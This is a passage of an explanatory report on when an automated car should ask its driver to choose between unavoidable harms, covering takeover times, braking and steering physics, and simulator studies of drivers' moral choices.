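# When an automated car should ask its driver about an unavoidable harm, how long it should wait, and how it could score the options

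## No-win scenarios and who is driving when they occur

An automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for some or all of a journey. Such cars may prove safer than human drivers, but they share the road with people who make sudden mistakes, and even a car with flawless sensors needs distance to stop. Some collisions will therefore be unavoidable, and in a few of them the car can still influence who gets hurt. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have debated since about 2014 how a car should behave in these cases, including whether it should ask a human to choose and how long it can wait for an answer.

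A no-win scenario is a traffic situation in which every available manoeuvre carries a serious risk of harm to someone. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) describes one. An automated car is driving itself along a single-carriageway road in an area with pedestrians when an oncoming human-driven vehicle swerves into its lane. The car detects the hazard and brakes, but too late to prevent a collision. It can stay in its lane and hit the vehicle head-on, swerve into the opposite lane and risk hitting another oncoming vehicle, or swerve towards the pavement and risk hitting a pedestrian.

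Each option in this oncoming-car case has an argument in its favour. If the car stays in its lane, responsibility for the crash rests with the driver who caused it, but a head-on collision could be worse for the automated car's occupant, who may have bought the car for its safety. Swerving into the opposite lane is perhaps less dangerous than a head-on crash, but it involves people who did not cause the emergency. Swerving onto the pavement is safer for the occupant but puts the pedestrian in great danger. Robinson and colleagues add that the buyer's wish for protection may conflict with the manufacturer's worry about liability.

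A no-win scenario differs from both an inevitable collision state and a trolley case. Roboticists use "inevitable collision state" for a state from which every possible trajectory eventually ends in a collision. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, takes the term from Fraichard and Asama, and one of his examples is a car boxed in by the queue at a traffic signal while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. That crash might injure nobody, so an inevitable collision is not necessarily a no-win scenario. Moral philosophers take the term "trolley case" from Philippa Foot's 1967 thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives three conditions for a trolley case on the road: the car has exactly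 two actions, the outcome of each is known, and the interests of the people affected conflict. In the oncoming-car case, the car has three actions and can only estimate their outcomes. Much of the dispute over how often such dilemmas occur comes from this difference.

### Who is there to ask

The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. The grades matter here only because they determine whether a person is available to make the choice.

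At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to act at once. When the oncoming vehicle swerves, she should already be braking or steering, without waiting for the car to ask. However, she may not be watching the road. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, cites a test-track experiment in which a quarter of the participants read while the car drove itself.

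In Level 3, or conditional automation, the automated driving system (the hardware and software that drives the car while switched on) handles the whole driving task within set conditions. The driver may write messages or watch a screen but must take over when the car issues a takeover request. The takeover time runs from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, and is typically a matter of seconds. The time budget is how long the driver has between the request and the moment the system can no longer cope. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on the regulation of automated driving, told Reuters, in a February 2026 report carried by TimesLIVE, that a Level 3 car has to keep driving for at least six seconds after the warning and "probably much more".

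If nobody takes over, the system carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop in or beside the lane. In the oncoming-car case, stopping in the lane amounts to choosing the head-on collision, at whatever speed remains after braking. Robinson and colleagues make the general point that a rule of only braking is itself a policy that someone has to defend.

A Level 4 car drives itself within a defined area or set of conditions without relying on a driver, so its front seat may be empty. In that case, human help comes through remote assistance, where a person outside the car responds to its queries over a data link.

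Robinson and colleagues assume that the car cannot hand control back to the driver. Goodall argues that the computer will probably keep control, because a crash can develop with very little notice and a driver who has just looked up may decide no better than a computer that has monitored the road all along. This is hard to dispute for a hazard that appears within a second or two. But when a vehicle has been weaving for half a kilometre, or the sensors detect an obstacle well ahead, the designer has to decide whether the car should ask the driver.

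### Three questions that constrain one another

A designer who wants a human to have a say must decide when the car asks, how long it waits, and how it chooses if no answer comes, and each decision limits the others.

A few seconds earlier in the oncoming-car case, the other vehicle has only drifted towards the centre line. A request at this point gives the driver the most time, but a crash is still uncertain, and the other driver may well correct the drift. Goodall describes how hard it is to tell a safe manoeuvre from a near-crash. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute recorded ordinary drivers on public roads, some of whom approached a stopped queue at speed and safely moved into a turning lane at the last moment. In the sensor data, this often looked identical to a near-crash, so the researchers had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. A car that raised a request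 at every such moment would, over time, make its driver less vigilant.

If the car waits to ask the driver until the other vehicle has crossed the line, the dilemma is real, but the gap is now closing at the combined speed of both vehicles. Swerving needs room, so it is the first option to be lost. The car therefore needs a waiting deadline, when it stops waiting for a human answer and acts on its own choice. If the deadline is too late, the driver will be choosing among manoeuvres that the car can no longer perform. The car can brake while it waits, as it does in Robinson and colleagues' description, which gains a little time.

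At the deadline the car needs some way to choose. It could use a harm score, a number for each manoeuvre that combines how likely and how severe its harms are, weighted by how much each person's harm, or each kind of harm, counts. Before the deadline, the score can also help the car decide whether to ask the driver and how long to wait. If one manoeuvre scores much better than the others under any weights a reasonable person would accept, a human has little left to decide, so the car has little reason to ask. If the best-scoring manoeuvre is to brake in the lane, the car can wait longer for an answer than if it is to swerve, because the car is already braking.

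### Level 3 cars and driverless taxis in late 2026

Level 3 is the only arrangement in which a private car can formally ask a driver who may be looking elsewhere. Few carmakers have sold Level 3 cars. Honda released the first, the Legend, in March 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot, which in 2023 became the first Level 3 system approved in the United States. BMW sold its Personal Pilot L3 from 2024 to mid-2026.

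Both German firms have since stepped back from Level 3. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* reports that BMW's system worked only on approved stretches of German motorway, in slow traffic, at up to 60 km/h. Customers did not think it worth the price. S&P Global put that price at €6,000 to €7,000 in an April 2026 analysis and reported that Stellantis had shelved its own programme in 2025. The Reuters report in February said Mercedes still planned an upgraded Level 3 system within a few years. Perez's more recent *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company's technology chief intends to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, which he does not expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030.

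Cost and liability explain much of the retreat. Developing a Level 3 motorway system can cost up to $1.5 billion, according to a McKinsey survey cited by Reuters, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. S&P Global treats the manufacturer as liable whenever Level 3 is active. American law is less clear, and a law-journal article quoted by Reuters says the technology may never reach the market without a quick regulatory solution.

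Other companies are heading the opposite way. Ford plans an eyes-off system on affordable electric models from 2028, and Honda has announced plans of its own. General Motors said in October 2026 that its system would start on an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then spread to large SUVs, pickups and crossovers, but gave no date for the wider rollout (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen expects its first Level 3 deliveries in the second half of 2027 at the earliest (新浪汽车, July 2026, *大众汽车集团：L3级自动驾驶能力最快将于2027年下半年启动交付*). China cleared its first Level 3 car in December 2025.

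Some taxis now operate without a driver to fall back on. Waymo leads this business in the United States, and Tesla runs a small service. When a Waymo car's software cannot resolve a situation, the car can send a question to remote staff.

The people available to resolve the dilemma are therefore not where it is likely to occur. A slow queue on a German motorway has no oncoming traffic and no pavement, so BMW's Level 3 drivers would not meet the oncoming-car case as Robinson and colleagues describe it. Driverless taxis work on city streets, where it could happen at any time, but the only person available to consult is remote and reached over a data link. An eyes-off car for ordinary two-way roads, which would bring the dilemma and the distracted driver together, is not yet available.

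### The dispute over how often such dilemmas occur

Some researchers think the subject is a distraction. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) lists the conditions the supposed dilemma requires. The driver must see the collision coming early enough to consider alternatives, have only one alternative, which is also fatal, and still be able to steer into it in time. The article calls that combination "vanishingly unlikely" and notes that such collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions.

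The psychologist Julian De Freitas has gone furthest in doubting no-win scenarios. In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) say that there is no evidence of human drivers facing instant choices between two fatal outcomes with no other way out, and that programming cars to anticipate such choices would not make them safer. They add that a car is unlikely to detect the personal details that many published dilemmas depend on, such as a pedestrian's profession. De Freitas and his co-authors later argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that these scenarios are "too contrived to be of practical use" and should not inform engineering or policy. A 2023 review, *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, summarizes their case as saying that the dilemmas are unlikely to occur on real roads, difficult to detect, and too hard to respond to reliably.

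The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives the doubters their best argument, because it does not depend on counting crashes. As Keeling summarises it, a car is unlikely to be in a dilemma if it is moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision, and at speeds where dilemmas do arise it is unlikely to have enough control to carry out a decision. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall reaches a related conclusion from the physics of tyres. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) argues that, given how little the car can know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving.

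Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, has answered objections of this kind for over a decade. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), he accepts that the classic dilemma is highly improbable and that most drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time for reflection. His first reply is that Americans drive some 4.8 trillion kilometres a year, so unusual situations should keep arising. In a 2016 paper reproduced in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan likewise argued that even low-probability events are bound to happen with millions of automated cars on the road. They added that the software must contain some rule for these situations whether or not they ever arise.

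The stronger reply is that a car distributes risk all the time. Goodall takes an example from a patent, in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise overall danger, it moves away from the truck and closer to the small car. This hardly matters on any one trip, but if engineers write such a preference into software, then over millions of kilometres truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have asked the drivers of small cars for their consent.

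Keeling even grants, for the sake of argument, that trolley cases will never happen. He points out that no ideal gas exists either, yet the ideal gas law is still useful for understanding real gases. Similarly, an idealised dilemma can help isolate which features of an action matter morally, and those features also occur in messier situations. This is a good defence of using dilemmas to think about weights, but it gives a carmaker no reason to build a device that detects them.

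The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The doubters criticise scenarios that force a choice between two certain deaths, and Goodall largely agrees with that criticism. Anthony and De Freitas accept that engineers may teach cars to prioritise avoiding pedestrians over avoiding parked cars, which is a judgement about whose harm matters more. The two camps still disagree about cases between these extremes, such as the oncoming-car case, in which there are several options, uncertain outcomes and perhaps a second or two of useful control. Such cases are absent from news and court reports, but this is weak evidence that they do not occur, since, as Goodall notes, a human driver who swerves by instinct may never realise that there was an ethical choice to make.

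The rarity of no-win scenarios is a stronger argument against asking the driver than against waiting for an answer or scoring the options. Suppose, with invented figures, that a no-win scenario with enough time for a question occurs once every ten million kilometres, and that the car mistakes an ordinary event for one every ten thousand. The driver would then face about a thousand false alarms for each real dilemma, and would probably stop taking the questions seriously long before a real one arose. A scoring rule avoids this problem because the car can use it on every trip to decide how much room to leave a cyclist or a truck.

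## How much time there is and how much a driver needs

Speed and tyre grip determine how much time passes between a collision becoming unavoidable and the impact. A driver who has been reading or watching a film needs time to look up, take hold of the wheel and work out what is happening. In a city, this takes longer than the time available. On a motorway, the two times are closer, and whether she can act in time depends on how much of the scene she has to understand first.

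### When braking can no longer prevent a collision

The simplest case to calculate is a fixed obstacle that comes into view late, such as a stopped lorry just beyond a bend. The time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's speed, v. In an emergency stop on a dry road, a car can decelerate at about a = 8 m/s², so it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing this distance by v gives the shortest time to collision at which the car can still stop, v/(2a).

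At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car needs 12 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent the collision once the time to collision falls below 0.87 seconds. At 130 km/h, the stopping distance is just over 81 metres and the threshold is 2.26 seconds. If more time than this remains, the car can stop, so there is no dilemma to ask the driver about.

Braking still delays the impact, because a slower car takes longer to cover the same distance. A car that brakes fully from the threshold takes v/a to stop, which is twice the time to collision at that point. This is 1.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.5 seconds at 130 km/h. A car that starts braking later hits the obstacle sooner than that.

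A no-win scenario leaves less time than these maximums, because a car that has braked for the full 1.7 or 4.5 seconds is barely moving when it reaches the obstacle. For a given starting speed, a more violent crash comes sooner. Full braking slows a car by about 29 km/h every second, so a car that brakes from 50 km/h and hits something at 30 km/h has only 0.7 seconds between the start of braking and the impact. A car that brakes from 130 km/h and hits something at 30 km/h has 3.5 seconds.

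In the oncoming-car case, suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h and are 40 metres apart when the other one crosses the line. They are closing at 100 km/h, so the time to collision is 1.4 seconds. If the automated car brakes fully and the other driver does nothing, the impact comes after 2.0 seconds, when the automated car has already stopped. Braking halves the closing speed but cannot prevent the crash. A larger gap would allow more time, but it would also give the other driver more time to steer back, so the collision would not yet be certain.

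Poor grip gives the car earlier warning that it cannot stop in time. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h can no longer stop in time once the time to collision falls below 6.9 seconds, and it may slide for almost 14 seconds. A brake failure has a similar effect. These unusual cases are the ones in which a driver might have time to answer a question.

### Steering and the limits of tyre grip

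The car may also be able to steer around the obstacle. If it accelerates sideways at a constant rate a, it needs √(2w/a) to shift by a distance w. To clear a stopped car, it must shift roughly 2 metres, which takes 0.71 seconds at 8 m/s².

Forward speed does not appear in this formula, so steering has the greatest advantage over braking at high speed. At 130 km/h, a car can no longer stop once the time to collision falls below 2.26 seconds, but it can still swerve until 0.71 seconds. At 50 km/h, the corresponding times are 0.87 and 0.71 seconds, only 0.16 seconds apart. Below about 41 km/h, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to swerve by 2 metres.

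Even 0.71 seconds is optimistic, because the front wheels take time to turn and the car is still moving sideways at about 20 km/h when it passes the obstacle. Straightening up carries it roughly another 2 metres across the road, possibly into the pedestrian or oncoming traffic. Moving over a full 3.5-metre lane and finishing parallel to the road takes at least 2√(w/a), or 1.3 seconds, where w is the lane width and a is the sideways acceleration.

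Braking and steering also share the same grip, because a tyre can exert only a limited total force on the road. Engineers draw this limit as a circle, meaning that the square of the braking deceleration plus the square of the sideways acceleration cannot exceed the square of the maximum total acceleration. A car that brakes at the full 8 m/s² therefore has no grip left for steering. If it eases off to 6 m/s², it can accelerate sideways at 5.3 m/s², and the 2-metre shift takes about 0.9 seconds.

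A car that brakes hard while it waits for an answer must therefore release the brakes early enough to swerve if that is the answer. The motorway car would hit the obstacle at 30 km/h in 3.5 seconds if it only braked. To clear the obstacle, it has to stop braking and start steering after about 2.5 seconds. In the city version, the time to collision is only 0.56 seconds when the brakes come on, so a 2-metre swerve is no longer possible.

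Himmelreich objects that a car in a dilemma will be going either too slowly to be in real difficulty or too fast to carry out a decision. These figures support the point about low speeds, where there is almost no interval in which a car cannot stop but can still choose. At motorway speed there is such an interval, and a computer could use it, although a swerve at the limit of grip leaves no margin for a wet patch or a worn tyre.

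### Why earlier warnings are often wrong

To give the driver more time, the car would have to ask before the collision became unavoidable. But some manoeuvre would then still avoid the harm, and the car should carry it out. Asking who should be hurt only makes sense if the car predicts that this manoeuvre will soon be impossible, and that prediction usually depends on what another person will do.

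Errors in such predictions grow quickly with time. Suppose an oncoming vehicle is drifting towards the centre line, and its driver may steer gently either way, with a sideways acceleration of up to 1 m/s². The vehicle could be half a metre to either side of its predicted position after one second, 2 metres after two seconds, and 4.5 metres after three, which is more than the width of a lane. The car therefore cannot predict whether the vehicle will be in its own lane or the car's three seconds ahead. Better sensors would measure the drift more accurately, but this uncertainty would remain because the other driver has not yet decided how to steer.

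These errors produce more false alarms the further ahead the car predicts, and because dangerous drifts are rare, false alarms can outnumber real emergencies. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thousand vehicles drift towards the line and correct themselves for every vehicle that crosses it and causes a no-win scenario. A car that predicts one second ahead and misjudges one harmless drift in a thousand raises about one false alarm for each real emergency. If it predicts three seconds ahead and misjudges one in twenty, it raises about fifty. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the car would then either wait for more evidence, which uses up the time gained by predicting earlier, or miss some real emergencies.

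Drivers may also mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm, for example if they look up and see an ordinary road. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) warn that this mistake is dangerous if the driver then decides not to respond.

A request only to watch the road burdens the driver less than a takeover request when nothing happens. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested such requests with 41 drivers in a simulator. The car asked them to monitor the road 12 seconds before a zebra crossing, and issued a takeover request 5 seconds before impact only if pedestrians crossed. The early request got drivers to look at the road, and they then took over better than with a takeover request alone. They also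 reported a lower workload and more trust in the system.

This works because the car's map shows where the crossing is, so the car does not need to predict a crash, and the request is not wrong if nothing happens there. But on a street with a crossing every few hundred metres, these requests would make the driver watch the road for much of the trip, and she would lose most of the benefit of a Level 3 car.

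### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers have not always measured takeover time the same way. Under the international standard ISO 21959, it ends when manual driving starts, and some studies treat a hand on the wheel as the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues prefer to measure up to the driver's first deliberate input, because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations and may be largely reflex. Researchers usually detect this input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent of its travel.

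Across 520 takeover cases in the literature, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In another 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers' means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from these data, but that figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary owners. If the manufacturers used trained test drivers who were watching the road, their times would show how fast a takeover can be, and a driver watching a film would need longer.

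The average also understates how much time slow drivers need, because takeover times have a long right tail. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take far longer. Suppose that times average 2.72 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for data of this shape, with an invented spread of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. Half the drivers would then respond within 2.3 seconds, but one in twenty would need more than 6 seconds and one in a hundred more than 9. Liang and colleagues conclude that a car designed around the mean could leave slower drivers without enough time to avoid a crash.

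Researchers have identified 23 factors that affect takeover time. Some concern the task, such as the road, the traffic, the surroundings and the design of the automation, and others concern the driver, such as tiredness, driving style and awareness of the situation. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent. Doing something else while the car drives slows their response, especially if the activity is mentally demanding. The evidence on age is mixed, with one study finding older drivers slower and another finding no significant difference.

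Many of these factors occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. A driver on a busy road late in the evening may be tired and also face a harder task. Experiments also differ in their participants, traffic and secondary tasks, so even studies of the same factor can produce different results.

How the driver takes back control also matters. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, had 30 drivers in a simulator take over by pressing a pedal, pressing a dedicated button or turning the steering wheel. On the last run, each driver came round a bend at 110 km/h and received a takeover request 5 seconds before reaching two crashed vehicles. The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers, particularly in this emergency. The button gave the slowest takeovers and the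 closest approaches to a collision. Picking an option on a screen would probably have the same disadvantage as the button, because the driver would have to find the control before using it.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and the results do not carry over directly to real roads. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2025) reviews the on-road research, including studies in which drivers responded faster on the road than in simulators, and became faster still over several rides. But one on-road study found that drivers needed at least 15 seconds to return to watching the road ahead as much as they do in normal manual driving.

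Some of the difference comes from the design of the experiments. Simulators let researchers stage dangerous events, but the traffic is less varied than on a real road and a crash hurts nobody. In most simulator studies, the takeover request also comes just as the hazard appears, so the measured time includes both getting ready to drive and reacting to the hazard. A real car could issue the request before the hazard came into view.

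### Taking hold of the wheel

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, separated these two stages on a test track near Gothenburg. Their 48 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Thirty-three sat in a car that appeared to drive itself, while a hidden driver in the back controlled it with a second steering wheel and pedals. The other 15 used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and the distance to the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver.

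After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a stationary balloon car about 3 seconds ahead. The takeover request had come earlier, when the balloon car was 9 or 18 seconds away. To take over, participants had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

On average, participants first looked at the car's display 0.8 seconds after the request and had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds, slightly before they looked at the road ahead. With the later request, they first looked at the road after 3.4 seconds and had switched off the automation after 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.9 and 5.0 seconds with the earlier request.

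Most participants in this small study had completed all these steps within about 6 seconds, but three of those with the earlier request took longer and are examples of the long right tail. Two failed to press the buttons correctly at the first attempt. The third had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook, and she had to sort all this out before she could drive.

Doubling the warning time made little difference to how fast participants got ready. An earlier literature review cited by Pipkorn and colleagues estimated that each extra second of time budget adds 0.27 seconds to takeover time. At that rate, nine extra seconds would have added about 2.4 seconds, but drivers on the track took only about 0.6 seconds longer to switch off the automation, and the true difference could plausibly be zero. The extra time mainly gave drivers longer to settle. They steered around the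 balloon car more gently after the earlier request, with peak sideways accelerations about 40 per cent lower than after the later one.

None of the drivers crashed. In an earlier study of the same scenario, about a third of drivers hit the balloon car after supervising a nearly perfect assisted driving system that gave them no warning. The contrast is good evidence for early requests. However, the test did not involve a no-win scenario. The drivers had 3 seconds and a clear way round, and at 70 km/h, their speed on straight sections, a car can still stop in time if the collision is at least 1.2 seconds away. They had to notice an obstacle and avoid it, without weighing who might be hurt.

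### Understanding the scene

A driver choosing between harms needs situation awareness, which means knowing enough about what is going on to work out what to do, including who is nearby, where they are and how fast they are moving. Lu measured how long this takes by showing 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic from a driver's viewpoint. The clips lasted 1 to 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a view from above and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

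Participants estimated the number of cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to about 7 seconds, and placed the cars more accurately up to about 12 seconds. Their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Lu explains that people must first find the cars before they can watch how they move. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants checked the mirrors often at the start and less often later.

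Drivers grasp speed last, and it is among the most important things for predicting harm. A driver who knows there is a car in the next lane but not how fast it is coming cannot judge whether swerving in front of it would be safe.

The exact figures depend on the method. Participants sat at a monitor with nothing to steer and had to rebuild the scene from memory, which may have made their awareness look worse than it was. But they were also young, mostly male and studying engineering, they expected the task, and the simulated traffic never braked or changed lanes. A driver interrupted in the middle of an email on a busy street could easily need longer. In an earlier simulator experiment that Lu describes, drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they were driving themselves.

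Lu then added an emergency. Thirty-two people watched clips at a simulated 100 km/h, some of which ended with a stationary car 19 to 22 metres ahead. Stopping from that speed takes 48 metres even when braking at 8 m/s², so braking alone could not prevent the crash. One, both or neither of the adjacent lanes was free, depending on the clip. Participants then chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or not take over.

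With 3 to 9 seconds of viewing, participants chose correctly in about 75 to 80 per cent of the emergencies, compared with about 95 per cent of the clips without an emergency. Longer clips did not improve their choices in the emergencies. Lu suggests this is because participants could only tell near the end which lanes were blocked. This is a serious problem for any plan to prepare the driver early, because the facts she needs to choose may not yet exist while she is preparing.

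The clips with both lanes blocked come closest to a no-win scenario. Participants braked without steering, which Lu counted as correct, in 107 of 125 responses to these clips, and steered towards an occupied lane in 12. The high success rate may owe more to habit than to judgement, since participants also chose to brake in roughly a fifth of the emergencies where they could have steered into a free lane.

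After the picture stopped in each clip, participants took an average of 2.1 seconds to select an answer. A real car at 100 km/h would have covered the remaining 19 to 22 metres in 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. Choosing with a mouse is slower than turning a wheel, but even so, most of these answers would have come after the crash.

Participants' choices also only loosely matched their memory of the scene. Some correctly steered right to avoid a car on the left but afterwards failed to place that car on the map. People can evidently act on information that they cannot report a few seconds later. This may be enough to avoid a collision, but it is less reassuring if the car is asking the driver for a considered choice that she can take responsibility for.

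Experts deal with the problem by staying aware the whole time. Bazilinskyy and colleagues drove eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority through real traffic jams in a car that appeared to drive itself at up to 60 km/h. The assessors sat in the back at a dummy steering wheel, with screens showing the view ahead and in the mirrors, and said what they were thinking. They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. Four of the urgent requests had started as non-urgent. The assessors also took over 43 times without a request.

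The assessors described taking over as immediate and reflexive, but they had generally been watching the traffic all along. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that using a Level 3 system safely requires active monitoring, which blurs its difference from Level 2. The evidence is limited because only eight people took part, and they were told to monitor the system and take over whenever they felt it necessary, so their vigilance is no surprise. The study does show that a quick answer would depend on the driver already paying attention.

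### The city and the motorway compared

The table compares the time needed for each step with the longest possible time before impact with a fixed obstacle on a dry road, which is 1.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The needed times start at the takeover request, except those for situation awareness, which count only time spent looking at the scene.

| What the driver has to do | Average or typical time | Possible within 1.7 s (city)? | Possible within 4.5 s (motorway)? | Source |
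|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the car's display | 0.8 s | Yes | Yes | Pipkorn and colleagues |
| Put a hand on the wheel | 2.7 s | No | Yes | Pipkorn and colleagues |
| Make a first deliberate input | 2.7 s | No | Yes | Liang and colleagues |
| Switch off the automation with buttons | 4.4–5.0 s | No | Barely | Pipkorn and colleagues |
| Know how many cars there are and where | 7–12 s | No | No | Lu |
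| Judge their relative speeds | 20 s or more | No | No | Lu |

In the city, a distracted driver can do little more than look at the display before the impact. Lu cites a simulator study in which only a few participants got through a hazardous situation safely with 2 seconds' warning, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did much better. An attentive driver who reacted in 1.14 seconds, the manufacturers' average, could touch the brake in time, but the car would already be braking.

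On the motorway, the average driver can respond in some way before the impact, but can't make an informed response. If the car will still hit the obstacle at 30 km/h, the last chance to swerve comes after about 2.5 seconds, slightly before the average participant in Pipkorn and colleagues' experiment had a hand on the wheel. Slower drivers would miss that chance by several seconds.

To give the driver even 7 seconds to find the cars around her, the automated car would have to ask well before the collision became unavoidable. On the motorway, it would have to ask at least 2.5 seconds before that point. In that time, a vehicle that steers gently at 1 m/s² can move 3 metres sideways, or most of a lane. In the city, it would have to ask at least 5.3 seconds before, and the same vehicle could move about 14 metres sideways, enough to leave the road.

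## How people choose between harms when they have seconds

Experiments with driving simulators suggest that when drivers have about two seconds to act, much of what they do is reflex. A driver who swerves in that time may have judged that hitting one pedestrian was less bad than hitting five, or she may have steered away from whatever was directly ahead without noticing who was in the other lane. The difference matters for a car that asks its driver, because the purpose of asking is to get her judgement.

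### A truck pulls out from behind a bus

In *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers’ Ethical Choices?*, Pradhan, Jeong and Ross (2019) put 16 licensed drivers in a simulator built around a full-size car. After 10 to 12 uneventful minutes, each driver met an oncoming school bus, and a truck pulled out from behind it into the driver's lane. The brakes failed at that moment. The driver could continue straight into the truck, swerve right into barrels or barriers, or swerve left, probably into the bus.

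Nine drivers steered left, towards the bus, three steered right and four did not swerve. Afterwards, they watched a recording of the scene and said which response they considered most ethical. Eleven of the 16 picked one that would spare the bus, but only seven had spared it at the wheel. Eight drivers had done the opposite of what they later recommended. The totals imply that six of them had steered towards the bus and later chose to spare it, while two had done the reverse. With so few drivers, this is weak evidence that driving and reflection lead to different choices on average. If they led to the same choices on average, a difference at least this large would still appear in almost three such experiments out of ten.

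Even if the gap is real, the drivers' values may not have changed under pressure. None of them described the crash as an ethical choice, and Pradhan and colleagues doubt that they all noticed the school bus. Fourteen pressed the brake pedal, which did nothing. Four of the 11 who spared the bus in the interview chose only to brake, so they may have been recommending a response they had already tried without success.

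Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, adapted this scene to separate moral choices from steering habits. Thirty-one undergraduates used a desktop simulator with a 17-inch monitor. The car travelled at a constant 56 km/h, and neither the brake nor the accelerator worked. Each student met six versions of the scene. In three, a truck pulled out from behind a bus, and in the other three, a bus pulled out from behind a truck. The two vehicles came into view 4, 5 or 7 seconds ahead, but the one behind always pulled out when it was 2 seconds away. Seeing the vehicles earlier therefore gave students more time to take them in, but not more time to respond once one pulled out.

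Students made the less harmful choice, usually sparing the bus, in 44 per cent of cases with 4 seconds of viewing, 74 per cent with 5 seconds and 61 per cent with 7 seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that more time to take in the surroundings leads to less harmful choices, although they did not expect the drop at 7 seconds. The individual results, listed here in the order the students saw the scenes, suggest another explanation.

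| Order | Vehicle that pulled out | Viewing time | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | 4 s | 65% |
| 2 | Bus | 5 s | 65% |
| 3 | Truck | 5 s | 84% |
| 4 | Bus | 7 s | 32% |
| 5 | Bus | 4 s | 23% |
| 6 | Truck | 7 s | 90% |

All the students saw the scenes in this order. More of them made the less harmful choice each time the truck pulled out than the time before, but fewer did each time the bus pulled out, even when they had longer to look. Repetition therefore explains the results at least as well as viewing time does, and the students may have settled into a habit as the drive went on.

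That habit was probably to avoid steering left, since students swerved right about twice as often as left. When the truck pulled out, swerving right and carrying straight on both counted as less harmful because both avoided the bus. When the bus pulled out, carrying straight on meant hitting it head-on, and the less harmful choice was to steer left into the truck. A student who never steered left would therefore do well in the first case and badly in the second without thinking about the passengers. On average, students made the less harmful choice 80 per cent of the time when the truck pulled out and 40 per cent when the bus did.

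Wang and colleagues note that the overall average of 60 per cent is significantly above 50 per cent. But they also counted driving off the road as less harmful, so a student who ignored the bus would not necessarily score 50 per cent. They add that students may not have thought hitting the bus was worse, because it was a city bus with no visible passengers.

The preferred direction also depends on the road. Most drivers in the earlier study steered left, perhaps because barriers blocked the right-hand side. *The Influence of Time and Location on Moral Dilemmas* (Miller, 2023), a master's thesis apparently based on the same 31 students, also covers scenes with pedestrians. Time pressure affected choices in the vehicle scenes but not in the pedestrian scenes, which is another reason not to generalise from the bus and the truck.

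### Five pedestrians or one

An experiment must include a comparison with an obvious right answer to show whether a driver failed to choose or failed to react. *Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020) included one. In a driving simulator, 32 participants drove at 72 km/h towards a pedestrian crossing that a bend and fog hid until 2 seconds before impact. Just before the crossing came into view, the screens repeatedly went blank for 2 seconds at a time to imitate a driver who keeps looking away from the road.

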